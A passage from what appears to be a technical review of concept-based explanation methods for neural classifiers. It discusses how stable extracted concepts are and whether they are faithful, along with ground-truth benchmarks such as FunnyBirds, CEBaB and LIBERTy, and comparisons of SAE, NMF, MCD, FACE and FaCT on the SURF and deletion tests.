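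k-means, the most stable of the three extractors under new samples, can fail here. Suppose its two centres in the toy classifier are the original inputs, (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3), and an input moves from (1.51, 1.49, 3) to (1.49, 1.51, 3). The network's score for class A falls from 6.02 to 5.98. But the nearest centre changes, so the concept scores switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the reconstructed score for A drops from 7 to 5. NMF with the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) gives concept scores of 1.51 and 1.49 before the change and 1.49 and 1.51 after it. A TopK SAE can jump like k-means when two concepts compete for the last active place.

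Importance scores can jump even when the concept scores don't. In the earlier example of a class score capped at 1, gradient times input assigns importance to both concepts when their scores add up to 0.99 and to neither when they add up to 1.01. With a linear decoder and head, the importance scores are as steady as the concept scores.

### Why stability is not faithfulness

An extractor that returned the same random directions every time would be perfectly stable but provide no information about the network. Nearly random directions can also do well on other tests. When Korznikov and colleagues kept an SAE's directions close to their random starting values, the SAE still explained 79% of the variance in a language model's activations, compared with 85% for ordinary training. Stability therefore means little unless the runs start from different random values. Paulo and Belrose note that every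 SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed, so agreement among those SAEs may be partly due to the shared seed.

When the seeds do differ, recurrence is better evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable concepts fell sharply, although many concepts still had convincing descriptions. Recurrence thus seems to reflect structure that the network learned, but it doesn't show that the head uses this structure. In the toy classifier, PCA returns (1, −1, 0) and misses the third activation on every run.

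Stable concepts can also fail to correspond to anything in the pictures. Fel, Lubana and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether single concepts could detect each object. On DINOv2, convex NMF was 76% accurate, compared with 81% for the much less stable TopK SAE and 94% for RA-SAE. Always answering "absent" would be right in 56% to 80% of cases, depending on the number of possible objects, so 76% and 81% are unimpressive.

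Conversely, concepts that change between training runs can still be accurate. Song and colleagues generated artificial activations from 80 known directions and trained SAEs with 160 concepts on them. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 between learned and true directions, but only 0.77 between the directions learned in two runs. The SAEs had twice as many concepts as there were true directions, and the extra ones differed between runs.

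Two sets of concepts may also describe the same part of the network equally well. In the toy classifier, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) cover the first two activations, as do (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). Both pairs give the same reconstruction, but on the first input, the first pair contributes 4 and 0 points to class A, while the second contributes 3 and 1. These explanations would still count as the same under the usual threshold, because each matched cosine is 0.71.

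Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the unstable concepts rarely recurred individually but together occupied much the same subspace in every run. They saw a similar pattern in an artificial example, where directions confined to a shared plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, while unrestricted directions nearly always did. They note that this mechanism may not explain every unstable concept.

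### What an unstable result allows one to conclude

If a concept doesn't recur across runs, the data and the method's constraints didn't determine it, so a single run isn't enough to claim that the classifier uses that particular concept. But this doesn't show that the explanation misdescribes the classifier. It also doesn't show that the classifier is erratic, because its weights didn't change between runs.

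How much this inconsistency matters depends on how the explanation will be used. Song and colleagues argue that consistency should be an essential criterion, because otherwise researchers have to reinterpret the concepts after every run and can't replicate one another's findings. Paulo and Belrose prefer to treat an SAE's concepts as one useful way of dividing up the activations. The stricter standard makes sense for an auditor who wants to report that a classifier relies on "road", but a concept from a single run may be enough for someone looking for possible errors to investigate.

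If the individual directions change but their subspace doesn't, one can report the subspace and its total contribution to the class score. In the toy example, this total is 4 points under either pair of directions. If the subspace changes too, it helps to check how much the unstable concepts contribute. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable and unstable concepts from GPT-2's reconstructed activations, taking four times as many unstable ones because they are active less often. Removing the stable concepts still damaged the model's predictions far more. Instability confined to concepts with little effect is a minor problem, provided one also checks the few inputs on which those concepts are active.

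Finally, two runs may produce explanations whose predictions conflict and can be tested. For example, one explanation may imply that removing a certain direction from the activations will lower the score for "car" by 4 points, while the other implies that it will make no difference. Ablating that direction in the original network can show which explanation is wrong, whereas further reruns can only show which prediction is more common.

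## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

Since nobody knows which concepts an ordinary classifier uses, researchers can't tell whether tests of fidelity, ablation and stability favour the right explanation. They therefore build cases in which they know part of the answer, by planting a clue in the training pictures, drawing pictures from removable parts, or changing one property of a text. In all of these designs, knowing how the data were made still doesn't tell researchers what the network learned from them.

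### Pictures with captions

TCAV, which ACE uses to score importance, measures how often a small step towards a concept raises the class score. The user supplies each concept as a set of example pictures. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) sometimes needed only 30 pictures per concept in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

Even a random set of pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the direction, typically 500 times, against new batches of random pictures. They keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5, since a meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. This check removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras at one layer, and kept "striped".

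One experiment tested the scores using pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. In one version of the data, the caption always named the object. In the others, each caption had a fixed probability, such as 30%, of being replaced by a random word. The researchers trained four networks, each with a different amount of caption noise, and measured their accuracy on pictures without captions. High accuracy meant that the network had relied on the object.

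For cabs, every network relied mainly on the object, even the one whose training captions were always right. For cucumbers, networks trained on noisier captions relied more on the object. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern in both classes. Without the accuracy check, anyone who assumed that a network would use a perfectly reliable caption would have marked the correct explanation for cabs as wrong. The check is only approximate, because a network that could recognise a cab from either the object or the caption would count as relying on the object.

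The heatmap study mentioned earlier, in which 50 people did little better than chance, used the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Participants were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Yeh and colleagues later wrote in a review that participants were almost always right with TCAV scores, but the original paper describes no such test. The experiment is evidence against these heatmaps, but it does not show that people do better with concept scores.

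The review also describes a test that compares two networks trained on the BAM data set, whose images show objects in various scenes. One network learns from object labels and the other from scene labels, so an object concept should matter more to the first. The test checks whether an explanation method ranks the two networks in that order, which doesn't require knowing the correct importance score for either.

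### Planted concepts

An extractor has to find the concepts itself, so testing it requires inputs in which every relevant concept is known. Yeh and colleagues included a set of synthetic images of this kind when they introduced ConceptSHAP, and report that the method found complete and interpretable concepts. Planted concepts allow a stricter test than the completeness score alone, because random directions can be highly complete, but their scores on the images won't match the record of which planted concepts each image contains. An evaluator can match extracted concepts to planted ones with the same procedure used to compare two runs of an extractor.

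In more recent data sets, the correct explanations are more complicated. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) builds images from 16 visual patterns, with random positions and sizes. Each of the three classes has two rules, and each rule involves eight patterns. Four must be absent, and the other four form two either-or conditions. A list of patterns with importance scores can't fully express such a rule. Even a network with perfect accuracy may not have learned the rules, since fewer patterns may be enough to tell the classes apart.

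In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate data for concept bottleneck models and let researchers set the type of input, the concepts and the quality of the labels. When a model fails, changing one of these at a time can show whether the architecture or the data was responsible.

### Birds with removable parts

Deleting part of a photograph usually produces a picture unlike any in the training data. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this by drawing artificial birds and including some with missing parts in the training set, so a bird without a beak is a normal input for the classifier. The 50 species combine 4 types of beaks, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tails and 6 of wings. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label divides the probability equally among them.

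The reference importance of a part is the fall in the class score when it is missing. Hesse and colleagues compare the order of these falls with the order of the explanation's importances:

correctness = ½ + ½ · (average rank correlation).

Correctness is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a reversed order and 0.5 on average for random orders. Suppose that removing the wings, tail, beak, feet and eyes lowers the classifier's score by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, respectively. An explanation that ranks the tail above the wings but is otherwise right has a rank correlation of 0.9 and a correctness of 0.95.

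Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, mostly heatmaps. All of them were weak on correctness. The explanations tended to identify the important regions but did not reliably show which mattered more. The ranking of the methods also differed between networks, so a ranking from one architecture may not hold for another.

They also examined ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares patches of a picture with stored patches from its training data. Of 1,000 patches, only 510 showed any of the same bird parts as the stored patch, and 26.3% of the patches contained no bird part. This tests whether the comparisons make sense to people. A network that actually matches a wing with a piece of background would fail, even though an explanation reporting that match would be faithful.

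The test did not include extractors such as NMF or SAEs. It could include them if someone converted their concepts into importances for the five parts, for example by using each concept's location in the picture. Hesse and colleagues warn that there is no single correct way to do such conversions, so comparisons between different kinds of explanation are not entirely fair. The researchers also assume that each part acts separately, so two parts that can substitute for each other may both get a low reference importance.

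### The causal effect of a concept

The birds' reference importances are a form of *causal concept effect*, which is the change in a classifier's output when someone sets a concept to a different value. For a concept that is either present or absent,

causal concept effect = average output with the concept set to present − average output with it set to absent.

A concept's causal effect can differ greatly from the difference in scores between inputs that have the concept and inputs that don't. In an example from the review by Yeh and colleagues, a classifier uses only colour, and 90% of the cats are white while 90% of the dogs are black. If it gives white animals a score of 1 and black animals 0, cats average 0.9 and dogs 0.1, so being a cat appears to raise the score by 0.8. But redrawing a cat as a dog of the same colour doesn't change the score, so the causal effect is zero. TCAV may still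 rate "cat" as important, because the directions for "cat" and "white" may lie close together.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) measured such effects for text. Paid workers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing only the food, service, ambiance or noise in each rewrite. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for every aspect and gave it an overall rating. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

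For a review x and its edited version x′, the measured effect is f(x′) − f(x). An explanation method estimates this effect without seeing x′, and the method's error is the average distance between its estimates and the measured effects over all pairs.

One pair changes "The food was average, but the service was terrible" to say that the food was above average. The majority rating rose from two stars to three. Suppose that a classifier with three classes gave the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

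| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Edited review | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Measured effect | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Explanation's estimate | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

Abraham and colleagues use three distances. The cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, measures only the difference in direction and is 0.03 here. The difference in length measures only the difference in size and is 0.51 − 0.28 = 0.23. The Euclidean distance reflects both and is √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.24. The explanation gets the direction of the effect right but underestimates its size by about half.

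For a BERT model that predicts one to five stars, the average errors were as follows, with lower values better:

| Method | Cosine distance | Difference in length | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random estimate | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

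The first method is a baseline that doesn't use the network's internal activations. It finds another real review with the aspect labels that the edited review should have, then takes the difference between the network's predictions for that review and the original. S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the network's output from the aspect labels. INLP removes a concept from the activations by repeated projection, a form of ablation. None of the other methods clearly beat the baseline overall, and TCAV and ConceptSHAP did no better than chance on the direction of the effect.

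Part of TCAV's failure may come from how Abraham and colleagues adapted it. They trained its "food" direction to separate reviews that mention food, favourably or not, from reviews that don't, so the direction gives little indication of whether the rating should rise or fall when the food goes from bad to good. ConceptSHAP normally finds its own concepts, but here it also received labelled directions, so the test covers its importance scores but not its search for concepts. The four directions had a completeness above 0.9 on every network tested, so an almost complete set of concepts can still come with very poor estimates of what each concept does.

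The edits are imperfect. In 176 cases, two people made the same change to the same review, and the resulting ratings usually differed by no more than one star. More seriously, an edit may change more than one thing. One pair that should differ only in ambiance consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the same sentence with "loved". Most raters gave the "hated" version one star and the "loved" version five. That edit reverses the writer's whole verdict, so an explanation that correctly attributed only part of the change in rating to ambiance would be penalised.

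### Counterfactuals from a generator

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace the human editors with a fully specified process. They write equations for how the concepts influence one another, draw a value for each concept, and have GPT-4o turn the values into a text. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, update every concept that depends on it and generate the text again. They keep the other inputs the same, including random numbers, the writer's persona and a template for the text. The three data sets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical forum posts and personal statements from job applicants.

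Concept effects in CEBaB and LIBERTy measure different things. CEBaB's editors tried to change one concept and hold everything else constant, whereas in LIBERTy a change of gender can also change the applicant's education and work experience. A classifier that ignores gender but rewards experience could then show an effect of gender. This effect is suitable for estimating how a decision would differ if the applicant had been of another gender, but not for determining whether the classifier uses gender itself.

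Toker and colleagues average the three distances from CEBaB into one error. They add *order-faithfulness*, the share of cases in which an explanation correctly identifies which of two changes would raise a class's probability more. These are averages over the data sets and models on which each method ran:

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text, by a network fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
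| Similar text, by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Edit by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE, which erases a concept's linear traces from the activations, ordered the effects no better than chance. Toker and colleagues used ConceptSHAP only to rank concepts over a whole data set. In each of the two examples they list, its top three included only one of the three concepts with the largest measured effects.

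Edits by language models did better than matched texts on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editing well, which helps when humans wrote the reference texts. The same reasoning would favour matched texts on LIBERTy, where they come from the same generator as the reference texts. Each benchmark may therefore favour methods whose texts resemble its own.

LIBERTy also confirms that a network may not learn the process behind its data. In the nurse interviews, gender had an effect of 1.27 in the equations behind the data, but between 0.74 and 1.31 in the three networks trained on the texts. Toker and colleagues rightly compare explanations with the effects measured on each network, not with the equations.

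Other work uses generated changes for different purposes. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) edits concepts in questions to check the explanations that language models give for their own answers. It reports each effect with a 90% credible interval, which is sensible when an effect is estimated from only a few edits. For images, *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) generates example pictures of a concept and uses an image-editing model to remove the concept from pictures of a class. It tests whether explanations respond to synthetic concepts as they do to real ones. This question has to be settled before the edited pictures can be used as cases where the right answer is known.

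### Using these tests on extracted concepts

Neither CEBaB nor LIBERTy tested a method that finds its own concepts. One could run an extractor on the original reviews, compute concept scores for both texts in a pair, and sum each concept's change in score times its importance. With a linear decoder and head, this sum equals the change in the reconstructed class score, so a set of concepts with perfect fidelity would pass even if none of them related to food.

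Checking which concepts account for the change is more informative. Suppose an edit to the food raises a class score by 3 points. In one explanation, a concept labelled "food" accounts for 2.7 of those points, while in another, ten concepts with unrelated labels account for 0.3 each. The first explanation has the better label, but the second may still be faithful, because the network may not represent food as a separate concept.

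Success with planted concepts may not carry over to real classifiers, mainly because planted patterns are few and distinct, and the experimenter can make them vary independently. The concepts a network learns on its own may overlap, occur together or lack a name. Failure is more informative, provided the test suits the method, because an extractor that misses a large, isolated pattern on which the network demonstrably relies is unlikely to find a subtle one.

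To test explanation methods on a model similar to a particular classifier, an evaluator can train a copy on the same data with a planted clue, such as a caption or an unusual word. Removing the clue from test inputs shows whether the copy relies on it. If it does, each extractor should find the clue and give it a high importance, and explanations that include the clue should score higher on the fidelity, ablation and importance tests than those that omit it. A measure that gives higher scores to explanations without the clue is also unreliable for judging explanations of the original classifier.

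## How the methods compare on image classifiers

A fair comparison of two methods for explaining image classifiers uses the same trained network, layer, number of concepts and held-out images for both. The number of concepts is the hardest of these to match. A method that finds five concepts for each of 101 classes has 505 in total, while a method that shares concepts across classes may have 100. In both examples, someone asking about a single class sees only five. A comparison should therefore report both the total number of concepts and the number shown for each class.

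### The SURF benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja come closest to these conditions. They tested seven methods with SURF, which multiplies each concept's score by its importance, adds up the results, and compares the sums with the network's output. Each method explained the last layer with five concepts per output. They found the concepts on training images, grouped by the class the network predicted, and measured the errors on test images.

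The first task was to classify objects with the ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the 101 classes of Caltech-101. The network classified about 96% of test pictures correctly. The last row of the table repeats the earlier result for an explanation made of random directions and random importances, one per class.

| Method | Score error | Probability error | Matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
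| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

The SAE's probability error is about half that of HU-MCD, but on average a fifth of the probability is still on the wrong classes. The rank correlation between the SAE's class scores and the network's was only 0.37, so the explanation does not reliably show which class came second or third. The correlation was below 0.15 for every other method. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

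Comparing only the predicted labels would have hidden most of these differences. Five methods give the same label as the network on at least 90% of pictures, but their probability errors range from 0.195 to 0.878.

CRAFT's two errors are about the same as those of the random explanation, yet it gives the right label nine times out of ten. The errors are probably high because of the scale of its Sobol indices, which, as explained earlier, aren't meant as weights. If the class scores are too small, softmax spreads the probability almost evenly even when the right class has the highest score. CRAFT's importances may therefore still rank its concepts well. Scale can't explain the errors of ConceptSHAP and CDISCO, because their labels were also almost always wrong.

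The other two tasks used photographs of faces. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, a small convolutional network called MobileNetV2 predicted which attributes from a list were present. For UTK-Face, a vision transformer (ViT) estimated the person's age.

| Method | Attributes: score error | Attributes: matching answers | Age: error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 2.83 | 96.6% | – |
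| SAE | 3.16 | 81.9% | 3.67 |
| ICE | 5.55 | 76.1% | – |
| CDISCO | 6.77 | 50.7% | 32.6 |
| CRAFT | 6.87 | 19.6% | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 7.75 | 51.0% | – |

MCD beats the SAE on attributes, narrowly on score error and clearly on matching answers. HU-MCD is missing because its masking requires changes to the network, and Kumar and Ahuja had those changes only for a ResNet-50.

CRAFT's 19.6% is far worse than random guessing. NMF scores and Sobol indices cannot be negative, so the weighted sum may have come out as "present" for nearly every attribute. If so, the network predicted that only about a fifth of the attributes were present, and always answering "absent" would match it about 80% of the time. ICE's 76.1% would then be worse than this constant answer, and the SAE's 81.9% only slightly better. Kumar and Ahuja instead compare both with random guessing and count them as clearly above chance.

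Only CDISCO and the SAE could run on the age task. ICE and CRAFT can't handle the ViT's negative activations, ConceptSHAP needs classes, and Kumar and Ahuja treat MCD as incompatible with ViTs. The SAE's explanation differed from the network's age estimate by 3.67 years on average, while CDISCO's differed by 32.6 years, which is too much to be useful. For comparison, the network's estimates differed from the true ages by 5.14 years.

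### Why most methods did badly

Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons. The first, described earlier, is that concepts fitted to pictures of one class work poorly on pictures of other classes. NMF makes this worse because its concept scores are not a linear function of the activations. MCD and HU-MCD also use separate concepts, but each of their concepts is a subspace and can cover more of the activations.

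Second, most methods don't require the concepts to account for the class scores. ConceptSHAP targets accuracy, which is a looser requirement. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD account for the full score only when they include the remainder that SURF leaves out.

Both reasons are plausible, but they don't explain the whole pattern. ConceptSHAP uses one shared set of concepts and still did about as badly as random directions. CDISCO failed on the age task even though it found its concepts on all the pictures, since that task has no classes. The SAE did best on objects although it was trained to reconstruct activations, not class scores.

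The importance scores are a likely cause of the differences between methods. MCD and HU-MCD take theirs from the head's weights, whereas CRAFT and ConceptSHAP don't. Kumar and Ahuja describe how they trained the SAE but not how they computed its importance scores, which makes the SAE's lead harder to interpret. They also had to rewrite part of CDISCO because the published code lacked the gradient calculation, and they used another group's version of ConceptSHAP after correcting its completeness score. ConceptSHAP had only 100 concepts to choose from, because Shapley values become too slow to compute with more. Kumar and Ahuja expect a larger set would have improved its results.

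### The same task on other networks

Kumar and Ahuja repeated the object task on VGG11 and InceptionV3, two older convolutional networks.

| Method | VGG11: probability error | VGG11: matching labels | InceptionV3: probability error | InceptionV3: matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.567 | 62.4% | 0.226 | 72.0% |
| MCD | 0.738 | 83.3% | 0.327 | 89.1% |
| ICE | 0.616 | 93.7% | 0.595 | 50.3% |
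| CRAFT | 0.844 | 51.0% | 0.652 | 8.4% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.884 | 1.1% | 0.754 | 9.7% |
| CDISCO | 0.936 | 0.4% | 0.847 | 1.5% |

The SAE has the lowest probability error on both networks, and its score errors, 0.47 and 0.35, are far below those of any other method. But it matches the network's label much less often than the best method, which is ICE on VGG11 and MCD on InceptionV3. Someone who only wants to know why the classifier chose a label could reasonably prefer that method to the SAE.

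The results depend as much on the network as on the method. CRAFT's share of matching labels falls from 90.6% on ResNet-50 to 8.4% on InceptionV3, while its probability error improves. Ranked by probability error, ICE is second to the SAE on VGG11 but behind MCD on the other two networks. A ranking from one network is therefore weak evidence of the ranking on another, even when both are convolutional networks fine-tuned for the same task.

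### FACE against ICE and CRAFT

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE, which extends NMF with a penalty for changed predictions, with the two NMF methods it builds on. Each method used 25 concepts per class. They tested the methods on ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, using images from ten ImageNet classes, five classes from COCO (a collection of everyday scenes), and four CelebA attributes such as "blond hair".

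The table gives the KL divergence between the class probabilities before and after reconstruction, where lower is better. Higher insertion and deletion scores are better, because the deletion score here is the area above the accuracy curve.

| Data and method | ResNet-34: KL | Insertion | Deletion | MobileNetV2: KL | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ICE | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.469 | 0.916 | 0.346 |
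| ImageNet, CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.400 | 0.886 | 0.646 |
| ImageNet, FACE | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.221 | 0.974 | 0.882 |
| COCO, ICE | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 | 0.631 | 0.906 | 0.485 |
| COCO, CRAFT | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 | 0.793 | 0.764 | 0.571 |
| COCO, FACE | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 | 0.296 | 0.974 | 0.905 |
| CelebA, ICE | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 0.121 | 0.858 | 0.385 |
| CelebA, CRAFT | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 | 0.160 | 0.960 | 0.592 |
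| CelebA, FACE | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 0.649 |

FACE scores best in every column. Its result on KL divergence mainly confirms that the training worked, since FACE is trained to reduce KL divergence. The insertion scores are related to KL divergence because an insertion curve ends at the accuracy of the full reconstruction. A method whose reconstructions change the label therefore can't get a high insertion score, however well it ranks its concepts.

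Deletion is better evidence for FACE's advantage. If the deletion curve starts from the reconstruction, a bad reconstruction lowers the starting accuracy and enlarges the area above the curve, which should help ICE and CRAFT. FACE still leads by a wide margin on ImageNet and COCO. On CelebA with ResNet-34, FACE scores 0.635 and CRAFT scores 0.604, a difference no larger than the variation between CRAFT's runs.

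FACE's importances are also the most concentrated, with a Gini index of about 0.9 or more throughout. The index is 0 when all concepts are equally important and near 1 when a few have nearly all the importance. Bhusal and colleagues count this concentration as simplicity. But if one concept carries most of the class score, deleting it will ruin the prediction, and the concept may be no more specific than the class itself (everything that makes a picture a church, for example). Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people can understand the concepts. They used only correctly classified pictures, so the results don't show how well the methods explain mistakes.

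The strength of FACE's penalty needs tuning for each data set. In their experiment on the number of concepts, Bhusal and colleagues set it to 0.00001 for ImageNet and COCO and to 100,000 for CelebA, where the insertion and deletion scores were high. ICE and CRAFT have no such setting. If the main comparison used the same values, FACE had an advantage unless they were tuned on separate images.

### HU-MCD against MCD and ACE

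Grobrügge and colleagues tested HU-MCD on a ResNet-50, using ten ImageNet classes and 500 validation pictures. They masked the concepts in each picture from most to least important and recorded the network's accuracy. They then repeated the test starting from a fully masked picture and adding the concepts back. HU-MCD did better than MCD and ACE in both tests, though its lead over MCD was smaller in the second, where ACE was close to random.

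The deletion test suits HU-MCD, although none of the methods trains on deletion. HU-MCD uses masking to help find its concepts, which are cleanly outlined regions that are easy to mask. ACE was at a particular disadvantage because its TCAV scores rank the concepts once for the whole class, while the other two methods rank them separately for each image. Grobrügge and colleagues also kept the original settings of ACE and MCD, so the methods may have used different numbers of concepts.

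SURF gives a less favourable result for HU-MCD. With five concepts per class, HU-MCD's probability error is slightly lower than MCD's (0.384 against 0.426), but MCD overtakes it when both have more concepts. Masking pixels tests the whole network, whereas SURF tests only the last layer. The reversal may occur because HU-MCD fits its subspaces to the activations of isolated regions, while MCD fits them to activations from whole pictures, the kind SURF measures. More concepts would then help MCD more.

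Whether ICE or CRAFT does better also depends on the metric. CRAFT has the better deletion score in all six of Bhusal and colleagues' comparisons, while ICE has the lower probability error under SURF on all three networks for object classification. Deletion uses only the order of the concept importances, whereas SURF uses their size, so CRAFT may well be better at ranking concepts and ICE at weighting them.

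HU-MCD's clearest advantage is that its concepts are easier for people to understand. Forty-one people were asked to match a highlighted region of an image to one of five concepts from the same class. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, compared with 20% for guessing. They called 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 46% for ACE and 50% for MCD. MCD's concepts were often recognisable one at a time but hard to tell apart. The difference in understandability between HU-MCD and MCD is much larger and better established than any difference in faithfulness.

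### FaCT and the consistency of its concepts

FaCT can't be compared with the other methods on equal terms, because the network it explains has its own concepts built in. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues evaluated it mainly with the *C²-score*, a new measure of whether a concept responds consistently to similar things in different images. The score uses features from the image network DINOv2 to measure similarity.

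For each picture I in which the concept is active, a heatmap shows which pixels activated it. The DINOv2 features, averaged over the pixels with the heatmap as weights, give a vector e(I) that represents what the concept responded to. Then

consistency = Σ s(I)·s(J)·cos(e(I), e(J)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different pictures and s(I) is the concept's strength in picture I, scaled so that the strengths add up to 1. The C²-score is the average consistency of the concepts minus the consistency of a "random concept" with random heatmaps.

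The subtraction corrects for the resemblance between pictures of the same class. Random concepts had a consistency of about 0 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class. Because consistency can't exceed 1, a concept confined to one class can score at most about 0.6 after the subtraction, while a shared concept can score close to 1. A class-specific concept with a consistency of 0.7 would therefore score 0.3 and rank below a shared concept with a consistency of 0.45.

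FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 in the last block of a ResNet-50, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of the same network without FaCT. In the third block of DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, the scores were 0.39 and 0.11. FaCT also scored higher than CRAFT, but this is weaker evidence because CRAFT's concepts are class-specific and came from a standard ResNet-50 instead of the B-cos version, and its heatmaps were enlarged from a coarse grid.

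Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed both the method and the C²-score, though they didn't train the method to optimize the score. The score measures readability more than faithfulness. For example, a network might use a direction that responds to both snow and white fur, and an accurate explanation that included this direction would get a low score.

In the user study, 38 volunteers rated the interpretability of concepts from 1 to 5 and gave FaCT's concepts far higher ratings than single channels. Every participant's ratings of the late-layer concepts correlated positively with the C²-score. Ratings of early-layer concepts were about 0.5 higher with heatmaps. The plotted gain is for concepts that scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and concepts selected for low ratings tend to score higher when rated again, so the heatmaps may have helped by less than 0.5.

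ImageNet accuracy fell by less than three percentage points relative to a B-cos network, on both convolutional networks and a ViT. This comparison leaves out any change in accuracy from switching an ordinary network to B-cos layers.

FaCT includes one experiment relevant to faithfulness. It kept the network and its concepts fixed and deleted concepts in the order given by different importance scores. The class score fell faster with the order from FaCT's exact contributions than with those from gradients or Sobol indices, especially at early layers. The Sobol indices were rougher than usual because, with thousands of concepts, there was time for only 4 sampling designs instead of CRAFT's 32. Part of the sharp initial drop came from deleting a few concepts that were active in every image and probably represent the average activations. FaCT's order still lowered the score fastest when those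 concepts were exempt from deletion.

### Post-hoc bottlenecks and the accuracy trap

Developers of post-hoc concept bottlenecks usually report classification accuracy, which they also train the new predictor to achieve. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that this measure is not very informative. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

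The next test used Elements, a set of drawn objects with known shapes, colours and textures. After each bottleneck was trained, a fixed rule replaced its predictor. This rule gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. The image models CLIP and DINOv3 supplied concept labels by comparing pictures with text. Grounding DINO is a detector that looks for objects named in words.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, trained predictor | Classes correct, fixed rule |
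|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor is almost perfect in every row. With Grounding DINO, the fixed rule is barely better than random guessing, which would be right in 1 of 36 cases. Its 85% concept accuracy looks good only because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a bottleneck that rarely predicts that a concept is present is usually right.

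Schmalwasser and colleagues propose two warning signs. One is for concepts that come from a different collection of pictures. They train a classifier on the activations to tell the two collections apart. If its error rate is ε, the measured shift is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for collections it can't distinguish and 2 for perfectly separable ones. On Elements, the shift had a correlation above 0.9 with the concepts' errors on the new pictures, and measuring it requires no concept labels for those pictures.

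When the labels come from another model, one check is how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the activations, though this is less convincing by itself. The correlation was lowest for Grounding DINO, at 0.142, so that model ranks ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 by this criterion, even though it did worst under the fixed rule.

All of these results concern whether a concept score matches its name, so they aren't comparable with the SURF errors.

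### General against architecture-dependent methods

| Comparison | Main measure | Was a method trained on it? |
|---|---|---|
| SURF benchmark | errors in class scores and probabilities | no, but MCD and HU-MCD take their importances from the head's weights |
| FACE, ICE, CRAFT | KL divergence; deletion and insertion of concepts | FACE on KL divergence; none on deletion or insertion |
| HU-MCD, MCD, ACE | deletion and insertion of pixels | no, but HU-MCD also uses masking to find concepts |
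| FaCT, CRAFT, channels | C²-score | no |
| Post-hoc bottlenecks | accuracy; match with true concepts | yes on accuracy; on true concepts only where training used their labels |

The SURF benchmark gives no reason to prefer architecture-dependent methods on principle. The SAE, which needs only activation vectors, had the lowest errors for objects on all three networks. But ConceptSHAP and CDISCO, which are also architecture-independent, ranked last, and MCD, which depends on a linear head, was best on attributes. How a method computes importance therefore predicts its faithfulness better than whether it is architecture-independent.

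Running SURF again with the head's own weights for each concept would test this directly, but the benchmark doesn't include such a run.

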